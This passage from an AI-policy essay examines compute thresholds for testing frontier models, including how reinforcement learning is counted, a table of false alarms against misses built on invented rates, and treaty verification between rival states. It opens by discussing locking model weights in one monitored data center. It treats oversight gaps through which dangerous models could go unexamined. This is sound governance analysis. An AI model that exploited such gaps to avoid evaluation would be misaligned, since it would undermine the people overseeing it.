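Scher and Thiergart see promise in securing the weights so well that they never leave one data center, and then watching that center closely. A more speculative idea is to run one layer of the model only at a monitored site, so that no copy elsewhere could work without that layer. But the layer would have to be very hard to reproduce, and a state that had trained the model would presumably have kept a copy.

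### Dangerous models below the threshold, harmless ones above it

Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, which is above the European threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025, took about a quarter as much and falls below the threshold, although it is much better at reasoning. A regulator who looked only at computation would therefore examine GPT-4 but not the more capable model.

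California's higher threshold excludes more models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figure for their training computation already includes reinforcement learning, so counting that stage would not bring them over the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

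Leaving reinforcement learning out of the computation count would create another gap. Lorica credits it with much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. If inspectors had cleared GPT-4o and then counted only new pretraining, a company could have turned the same base model into something like o3 without triggering another test. This gap probably matters more than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when developers began to emphasize reinforcement learning.

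Officials can correct some of these errors case by case. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it is safe. Between rival states, either exception would invite a dispute. Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes add other measures to the threshold, but the alternatives have problems too. Nobody has a standard way to score the quality of training data, and a threshold based on a model's abilities would require an initial test to decide which models need further testing.

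A threshold that catches a harmless model does much less damage if it triggers tests than if it triggers a ban. Testers could quickly clear an enormous weather model that produces only forecasts, and its developer would lose some time and perhaps some secrets.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Supporters can say that this design joins a number that inspectors can check to a test aimed at the actual danger. Critics can reply that it inherits an unreliable proxy and an unreliable test. Both are right, about different mistakes. Let m be the share of dangerous models below the threshold and s the chance that a test recognizes a dangerous model. The combination catches a share

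(1 − m) × s

The combination wrongly stops a × f of all harmless models, where a is the share of harmless models above the threshold and f is the chance that a harmless model fails the test. The table uses invented values of 30 percent for m, 80 percent for s, 10 percent for a and 5 percent for f.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ban every model above the threshold | 30% | 10% |
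| Test every model | 20% | 5% |
| Test only models above the threshold | 44% | 0.5% |

When only models above a computation threshold are tested, a dangerous model goes undetected if it falls below the threshold or passes the test, so the combination misses more dangerous models than either rule alone. It also leaves almost every harmless model unrestricted, which is probably why governments have found it easier to adopt than a ban.

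Negotiators can recover some of the lost safety by lowering the threshold, since a developer that crosses it only has to have its model tested. If that reduced m to 5 percent, the share of dangerous models missed would fall to 24 percent. But evaluators would have more models to test. If a thorough evaluation took six people six weeks, a unit of 36 people, like the one in Brussels, could complete about 50 a year.

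Verifying this kind of treaty is harder than verifying a ban, because inspectors need secure testing as well as the inventory of chips. They still need the inventory because a state that hides a training run also avoids the test. The treaty's strength then depends on its rule for inconclusive results. If a model must stay on hold until its developer proves it safe, the treaty works almost like a ban with exemptions. If work can continue until inspectors prove the model dangerous, a state may have to do little more than declare its models and let inspectors test them.

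The two governments would also need a way to settle disagreements about whether a model passed. If either institute could halt a model alone, the state that was behind could fail every advanced model its rival built. If both institutes had to agree to a halt, each government could protect its own country's models by having its institute refuse. An institute from a third country could cast the deciding vote, but both governments would have to give it the access they were reluctant to give each other.
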